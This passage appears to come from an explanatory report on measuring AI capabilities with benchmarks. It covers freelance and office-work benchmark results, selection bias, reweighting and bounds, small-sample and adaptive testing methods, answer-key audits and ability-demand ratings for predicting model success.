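A system near zero has to improve a great deal to gain a few points, so much of the progress took place while the score was still very low. The score rose 13 points by mid-2026 and another 25 by November, which looks like a sudden acceleration, but the first gain was larger on the log-odds scale that item response models use, at 2.0 units compared with 1.3.

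Some of the rise also came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the first agents had a one-hour limit for projects that took people days, and that their computers lacked much of the relevant software. For the mid-2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when a task needed one. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the original agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out.

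Nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, but better models must account for a large part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the makers had extended the time limit and added software. Fable 5 later scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 under broadly the same conditions, though it had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The Center for AI Safety says Fable 5 needed the larger budget because of its higher prices.

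### Realistic tests have filters too

In February 2026 Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks that aim to measure economically valuable work:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Where they come from | Mostly old freelance projects | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | Written by experts in 44 occupations |
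| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | A language model, against a checklist | People, against a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Treating each of these scores as the share of digital work that AI could do would give very different answers, even though the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, held the record on both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents.

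Much of the difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. The Remote Labor Index includes only work whose results judges can see or hear, so it leans towards video, design and 3D models, which AI was weak at. It also leaves out back-end programming, which probably lowered its scores because models are good at code. APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder. GDPval gives the system everything it needs in the instructions and a few files, so the system doesn't have to work out what matters.

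All three scores are also too high as a measure of whole jobs, because each task is a single request with no questions or feedback and leaves out a company's policies and unfinished business. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean that AI could do these professions from end to end. They would expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

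The systems' success rate did not fall on freelance projects that take people longer, as it does on the software tasks behind METR's time horizons. The systems could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. A system's time horizon on software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects it can complete.

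### Scores that were too low

The clearest case of a benchmark understating what a system could do in use is Epoch AI's own test. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is still informative, but it applies only to the tasks that remained. With the chart task included, at least one model would probably have met the standard on one task out of 12.

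The first freelance results were too low for a different reason. The agent had one hour and the wrong software, so the results didn't measure what it could do with a day and the right tools. A company that gave it better tools might have got more from it than you would expect from the 2.5% result.

Tests of code can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes this to programmers writing the tests to check one specific change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in most of the tasks that a strong model kept failing, but both findings could be right, because a change that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for another reason. METR's sample was also small and not random.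 Even if it had been random, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected solution could have been as high as 19%.

Developers' reports of their models' achievements support the same conclusion as these cases. Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Later that month, Fable 5.2 failed to meet the employee standard on any of Epoch's tasks. Both results can be right. A list of achievements shows what a model can do at least once, usually with experts choosing the problem, but it omits the failed attempts. A score of zero on a handful of office tasks doesn't measure a model's ability to solve problems in black hole physics.

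### The case for benchmarks

Artificial tests can still be useful alongside realistic ones. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) argues that a good benchmark can address broader questions than whether AI can do one particular task, such as whether models can do only what their developers trained them for. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, which makes special training unlikely. On MirrorCode, which asks models to build large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These arguments compare two results, so they can hold even if MirrorCode is a poor estimate of how well models program in general.

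Benchmarks can also give early warning. In EBR-bench, an AI plays a long board game repeatedly to see whether it learns from experience. By August 2026 models had shown little or no sign of this, so the benchmark was mainly useful for noticing if that changed. Epoch AI considers the question important because if a system gets better with practice after release, tests before release can't set an upper limit on what it can do. Epoch AI also argues that trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index are very useful for detecting an acceleration in AI progress.

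The Remote Labor Index supports this defence. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its best score rose from six projects to ten, a change small enough that chance could explain it. Anyone tracking progress in those months needed easier tests that showed improvement. Brand and Burnham also expect progress on all three benchmarks they reviewed to accompany real usefulness.

Epoch AI makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but it has also published one of the sharper attacks on them. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, calls it "fundamentally flawed" to predict job automation from complex benchmarks, and compares this to searching under a streetlight. Its main example is GDPval, on which models did very well soon after its release. The two pieces are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the February piece criticises using a benchmark to predict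 when AI will take over a job, while the August piece mostly defends using benchmarks to compare models, skills and dates. The August piece also accepts that most benchmarks set narrow tasks. Its author's favourite test of whether AI can do a whole job is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

### Few tasks, expensive judges and changing conditions

The café is a sample of one, and the other realistic tests are small too. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in Epoch's October round, a measured gap of 17 points would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 34. The 240 freelance projects are enough to establish the rise since 2025, because the interval for 41.3% runs from about 35% to 48%. But they are too few to separate models with similar scores, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, when Opus 4.8 led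 by five projects.

Adding more tasks would be expensive. At $150 per project, one run of Fable 5 on the whole Remote Labor Index could cost up to $36,000, not counting the human judges' pay. The Remote Labor Index tried replacing the judges with an AI agent tuned to match human verdicts on four earlier models. The agent was far too generous to newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

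The studies use different tasks, judges and working conditions, so nobody can combine them into a standard discount for converting a benchmark score into a success rate at work. Even within METR's review, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for the documentation tool Sphinx and 43 for the testing tool pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect a stricter maintainer as easily as a harder project.

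## How well correction methods work

Repeating each item reduces run-to-run error and adding items reduces item-sampling error, but neither reduces selection bias. Evaluators who can't build a new benchmark can reweight the existing items, run only the most useful ones, remove faulty ones, or rate the abilities each item requires and use those ratings to predict results on other tasks. Some of these methods bring the score closer to the target success rate, while others only reproduce the benchmark's own score with fewer items.

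### Weighting items to match the domain

Take the domain that is half easy and half hard, and a benchmark with 100 easy and 500 hard items. System A solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 240 of the 600, so it scores 40% when its target success rate is 60%. To correct this, an evaluator sorts the items into the two groups, works out A's success rate in each, and averages the two rates by the groups' shares of the domain:

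0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

Each group adds W²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of this estimate, where W is the group's share of the domain, p is the success rate in the group and n is its number of items. The standard error is therefore

√(0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7/500) ≈ 1.8 points

With 300 easy and 300 hard items, the standard error would be 1.6 points, so the shortage of easy items reduces precision only slightly here. If only 10 of the 600 items were easy, each would count as much as 59 hard ones, and the standard error would be 4.8 points.

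Reweighting also moves system B from 49% to 57.5%, which puts A back in the lead by 2.5 points. But 600 items are too few to establish that lead, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points before any reduction from pairing the two systems' results by item.

The correction is only as good as the weights, and the benchmark's own items can't reveal the domain's true mix.

Weighting also requires the items in each group to be typical of the tasks they represent. The Dutch polling firms described earlier had adjusted their volunteer panels and still did much worse than a random sample. Weighting can't fix a panel whose members vote differently from other people in the same group. Likewise, a benchmark's easy items may be more clearly worded than the easy tasks users give a model, and giving those items more weight would then make the score too high.

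### Tasks that nobody has graded

If a benchmark leaves out some kind of task entirely, there is nothing to weight. Suppose the easy and hard tasks make up only four-fifths of a wider domain, and the remaining fifth consists of tasks that the evaluator has no way to grade automatically. System A's success rate over the wider domain is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × u

where u is its unknown success rate on the ungraded tasks. If A fails all of them, the total is 48%, and if it solves all of them, the total is 68%. The data can't place the true rate any more precisely than that. Allowing for sampling error at both ends stretches the range to about 45–71%.

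The gap between 48% and 68% equals the missing share of the domain, so thousands of extra easy and hard items would not narrow it. System B's range, 46% to 66%, overlaps this one, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better.

The range narrows if we assume that A does no better on the ungraded tasks than on the graded ones. Its rate is then at most 60%. The assumption is plausible, since developers find it easier to train models on tasks that a program can check, but it is still a guess because there is no evidence about the ungraded tasks.

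Paying people to grade a few of the missing tasks would help much more. If they graded 50 of these tasks, chosen at random, the evaluator could replace the 20-point range with a single estimate that has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Estimating the full score from 100 items

Other researchers have tried to make benchmarks cheaper to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that running one model on the whole HELM collection took over 4,000 hours of processor time, or more than $10,000 for a model with paid access. The researchers wanted to get nearly the same scores from about 100 items per benchmark.

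Their method relies on results from models that have already answered every question. For MMLU, they collected the results of 395 models and used three-quarters of these models to fit an item response model that allows for several abilities. This gave each question a short list of numbers describing its difficulty and the abilities it draws on. They grouped the 14,000 questions into 100 clusters based on these numbers and kept the most central question in each cluster.

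A new model then answers only those 100 questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. The fitted item response model predicts how the new model would do on the remaining questions. The final estimate combines the weighted score with these predictions.

The average error on MMLU was under 2 points, and almost every model's estimate was within 4. For a model that scores 60%, a random sample of 100 questions would have an average error of about 3.9 points, and matching the method's precision would take about 380 random questions. The errors stayed small when Maia Polo and colleagues held back the most recent models for the test. But they warned that errors could grow if capabilities increase rapidly or if models fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, and they advised updating the selection of questions regularly.

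The method estimates the score on the full benchmark, not the target success rate. If it worked perfectly on the 600 easy and hard items, it would report 40% for system A. Any selection bias in the benchmark carries over into the estimate.

### When new models are stronger than old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method had the full results of some models and had to estimate the full scores of the others from 50 answers each. In one test, the models were split between these two groups at random. In the other, the methods had full results for the weaker half of the models on each benchmark and had to estimate the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a laboratory tests its latest model.

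These are the average errors of four of the methods, in percentage points:

| Method, using 50 items | New models similar to known ones | New models stronger than known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The blended estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample plus corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression method picks 50 items at random and uses models with known full scores to learn how to predict a full score from the answers to those items. When the new models were similar to the known ones, it did better than most methods that chose their items carefully, so the choice of items mattered less than people had assumed. When the new models were stronger, its error was about three times that of the plain average.

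A regression can fail this badly because it pulls unusual results towards the scores it was fitted to. Suppose the known models average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score on 50 random items has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best rule for models of this kind moves each score about a third of the way towards 45%. This is sensible when a model of a known type gets a lucky sample, but it gives a new model whose true score is 85% an estimate of about 72%.

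Only the method in the last row of the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the plain average on stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the known models' results on that item, then uses the 50 real answers to measure and correct the error in its predictions. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't make it consistently too high or too low. The method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the improvement was small and almost disappeared with 200 items.

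On stronger models, the estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* was no longer better than the plain average, but it was hardly any worse. This doesn't contradict the good results that Maia Polo and colleagues got on recent models, because many recent models are no better than older ones.

In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's averages, doubling the size of the random sample beat every method for stronger models. A random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, and no method did better than 4.0 with 50. They write that doubling the sample also beats every method when the new models resemble the known ones, but their averages don't quite support this. For those models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, and a random sample of 100 had an error of 3.3.

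### Tests that adapt to the model

In computerised exams for people, the next question often depends on the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do the same with language models. They fitted an item response model to the results of 102 earlier models, separately for each of six benchmarks, to get every item's difficulty and discrimination. The test then runs as follows:

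1. The model answers a first item, which is the same for every model.
2. The program estimates the model's ability from all its answers so far.
3. It picks the unused item that gives the most test information at that ability.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up the budget of items, and reports the final ability.

An adaptive test usually gives a model a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. It also favours items that sharply separate strong models from weak ones. Since each model gets items near its own level, a strong model and a weak one may both answer about half correctly. Comparing them therefore requires their ability estimates rather than their percentage scores.

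Hofmann and colleagues tested the adaptive method on six models at 61 to 94 stages of their training. They checked how well a ranking on one benchmark predicted the ranking on another meant to test the same ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. With 10 items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20 places with a random sample and 10.1 with the adaptive test. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places, so most of the adaptive test's advantage had disappeared.

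Scores from adaptive tests also varied less from one stage of training to the next. On a measure of this variation where lower is better, adaptive tests of 100 items got 6.1 and random samples of the same length got 19.8. The fixed 100-item sets from *tinyBenchmarks* did worse than random samples, at 30.5.

To separate the effects of the method's two parts, the researchers also estimated abilities from randomly chosen items. Estimating abilities accounted for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, while adaptive selection accounted for most of the reduction in variation. Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty items. In MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

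An evaluator can also stop the test once the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so no fixed number of items would have suited both stages.

Adaptive testing works less well for models stronger than those used to set the item difficulties. If none of the 102 earlier models solved an item, the fitted statistical model gives it the same maximum difficulty as every other unsolved item. A much stronger model soon reaches these items, and their estimated difficulties don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with newer models. They tested the method on models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at points during their training, so the results don't show how well it would separate today's best systems.

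Researchers can check the validity of an adaptive test drawn from one benchmark by seeing how well it predicts the ranking of models on a second. If both benchmarks leave out the same kinds of task, the test can predict that ranking well and still give wrong results for the target domain.

### Finding items with wrong answers

Wrong answer keys are a separate problem. Checking every key by hand is slow, so *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for items on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do.

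They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models. Some of the benchmarks ask factual questions, including multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. Others ask which of several responses is best, and developers use them to test models that grade other models. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

This is the earlier curve with two extra numbers. The chance of matching the key is c for a very weak model and d for an arbitrarily strong one. They fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the version with d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the item is suspect.

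The method flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel checked the flags against GPT-5.4's assessment of each item, which was based on arguments generated by several strong models. By that assessment, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect were mislabelled. In one, a question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as best was that women are expected to lead meetings.

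A simpler check, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% compared with 95% for the fuller method. The fuller method also needs a fairly large panel of models. Its precision on the top 100 items was still 97% with 57 models but fell to 71% with seven.

Many of the errors came from rules that benchmark makers used to label items automatically, such as treating a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others came from older benchmarks that the makers copied without checking.

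The audit can't prove that an answer key is wrong. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the pattern looks exactly like a bad key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. GPT-5.4's verdicts are not conclusive either, because it may share other strong models' mistakes. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but all the models could still share some errors.

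Deleting flagged items without review could introduce a new selection bias. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and an audit flags 50 of the items it failed. If 30 of those have wrong answer keys and 20 are sound but difficult, the system's score on the sound items is 900 out of 970, or 92.8%. Deleting all 50 would raise the score to 94.7%, because it would also remove the 20 sound items that the system failed.

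Bad items can help reveal whether a model has seen a benchmark, because a model that hasn't should seldom agree with its mistakes. One grading model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged answer keys in the benchmarks that ask for the best response, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or excessive tuning to these benchmarks, but they can't confirm either without the training data.

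### Rating what an item demands

Reweighting requires comparing the items in a benchmark with the tasks in a domain. Difficulties estimated from past results can't be used for this, because nobody has run a panel of models on most of the domain's tasks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating tasks by what they require, which is possible before any model has tried them.

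Eleven of the 18 scales describe general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much there is to do, both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple sums that count as one item take no more mathematical skill than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

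Each scale runs from 0 to 5+ and has written rules for every level. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the rules include three example items per level. The preprint also describes a well-known puzzle in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

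To build a system's profile, the researchers run the system on these items and analyze one scale at a time. For each level, they keep only items whose ratings on the other scales are no higher than that level. Otherwise a system might seem to fail at level-2 arithmetic because of level-5 chemistry in the same item. They then fit a logistic curve to the system's success rates across levels. The system's ability is the area under the curve, which corresponds to the level at which it has an even chance of success. Unlike in item response theory, the result doesn't depend on which other systems took the test.

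The profiles can explain scores that otherwise look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model, R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA, and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easier and harder versions of OlymMATH, a competition-maths benchmark. All of these supposedly test reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning level was 4.5, while a typical GSM8K problem requires only 2 and the harder OlymMATH problems require about 4 or 5 on several scales. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH but more scientific knowledge.

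Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their makers claim. They required a benchmark to have a high average rating and a wide spread of levels on the scales it was meant to test, and low averages on all the others. None of the 20 benchmarks passed. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but it met the first requirement only on the scale for attention to detail. The cutoffs are debatable, since a benchmark of only level-3 arithmetic questions would fail for lack of spread even though it tests arithmetic.

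### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

The hardest test of the ratings is whether they can predict results on new tasks. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to turn an item's ratings into a probability of success. They measured how often it gave a higher probability to an item the model solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Items to predict | Solved item ranked above failed item | Average gap between predicted and actual success |
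|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models, which were also easier to predict. The researchers, who now call themselves the ADeLe Team, later published figures for each model. The unweighted averages of those figures are about 0.01 to 0.02 lower for the first two rows.

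A version of the language model LLaMA, trained to predict success from the text of each question, did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks. It scored 0.79 on tasks left out of training, only slightly worse than the ratings, but its performance fell much further on new benchmarks. Users can also see from the ratings why a failure is predicted, which they can't do with the LLaMA predictor.

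For an individual task, 0.75 is a modest result, because the program would rank a failure above a success one time in four. The small gaps in the last column are more useful for estimating averages. An evaluator could rate a random sample of tasks from the target domain, predict the system's chance of success on each and average the predictions. Nobody would have to grade any answers, and the random sampling would provide the right mix of easy and hard tasks.

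No one knows whether the predictions would be as good outside benchmarks. The "new" benchmarks in the test came from the same collection of 20, which were all in text and had answers the researchers could grade. If hard-to-grade tasks are difficult for reasons the 18 scales don't cover, the predictions could be badly wrong, and an evaluator would find out only by having people grade some of those tasks.

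The ratings can also help choose items for a benchmark that no model has taken yet. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for assuming that new models will fail on the same items as old ones. They grouped items by their ratings on 16 of the scales and picked one from each group. With 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, they used 2% of the questions, about 50, and the average error was 2.9 points. This is only a little better than random sampling, since 50 random questions would give an average error of about 3.4 points for a model that scores 10%. Like *tinyBenchmarks*, the method estimates the score on the full benchmark, so its estimates have the same selection bias as that benchmark.

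### Objections to the ratings

The ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o, so Zhou and colleagues checked them against those of five people, who rated a sample of the items and then agreed on a common set. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the common set averaged 0.86 across the scales. The people's agreement with each other had averaged 0.83. The paper's supplementary information lists further checks, including ratings by two other language models and a test of the effect of altering the ratings.

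This is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the rules as people do, but weaker evidence that the rules capture what makes a task hard for an AI system. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how models performed. But ratings based on the rules predicted results on tasks the program hadn't seen, which they couldn't have done if they were unrelated to difficulty for models.

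However, some of that success may have little to do with ability. According to the preprint, an important part of the predictability comes from how unusual, long and guessable an item is. A program can use these features to predict well even if the ratings for reasoning or knowledge are poor. The scales also overlap. The learning and abstraction scale has correlations above 0.8 with the scales for critical thinking and logical reasoning, so high ability on one of the three is hard to tell apart from high ability on another.

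The choice of 18 scales, rather than three or 50, is also open to question. The ADeLe Team replies that deriving scales from the data has problems too. Factor analysis finds only abilities on which the tested models differ, so it misses any that all of them have or all of them lack. One study of language models found three factors and another found one. The team makes the same criticism of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks included. It considers the initial choice of scales less important than whether they predict results, and the Nature paper reports that two rival classifications of tasks predicted results less well.

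The most serious limitation today is the age of the ratings. The first version dates from March 2025, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. Very few items reach level 5 or above, so the items can become saturated even though the scale has no upper limit. When the researchers fit a system's curve, they add an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. The estimated ability of a system that solves nearly everything up to level 4 therefore depends heavily on that point.

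### Which errors each method reduces

The table includes repeated attempts, NIST's mixed models and pooling several benchmarks for comparison.

| Method | Run-to-run error | Item-sampling error | Difficulty mismatch | Missing kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Reduces it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mixed models | Separate it from variation between items | Give narrower intervals if their assumptions hold | No effect unless someone supplies the domain's mix | No effect |
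| Pooling benchmarks | Reduces it if there are more items in total | Reduces it | Helps only if the benchmarks' biases differ | Helps only if another benchmark has the missing tasks |
| Reweighting | Can increase it | Can increase it | Corrects it if the weights are right | No effect |
| Bounds | No effect | No effect | No effect | Show how large the error could be |
| Estimating the score from fewer items | Usually adds some | Limits what is lost by using fewer items | Keeps the benchmark's | Keeps the benchmark's |
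| Adaptive testing | Reduces it for a given number of items | Reduces it for a given number of items | Allows for item difficulty, but a success rate still requires the domain's mix | No effect |
| Item audits | No effect | No effect | Remove items that only look hard because the key is wrong | No effect |
| Demand ratings | No effect | No effect | Correct it if someone rates a fair sample of the domain | Give predictions, which remain untested until someone grades such tasks |
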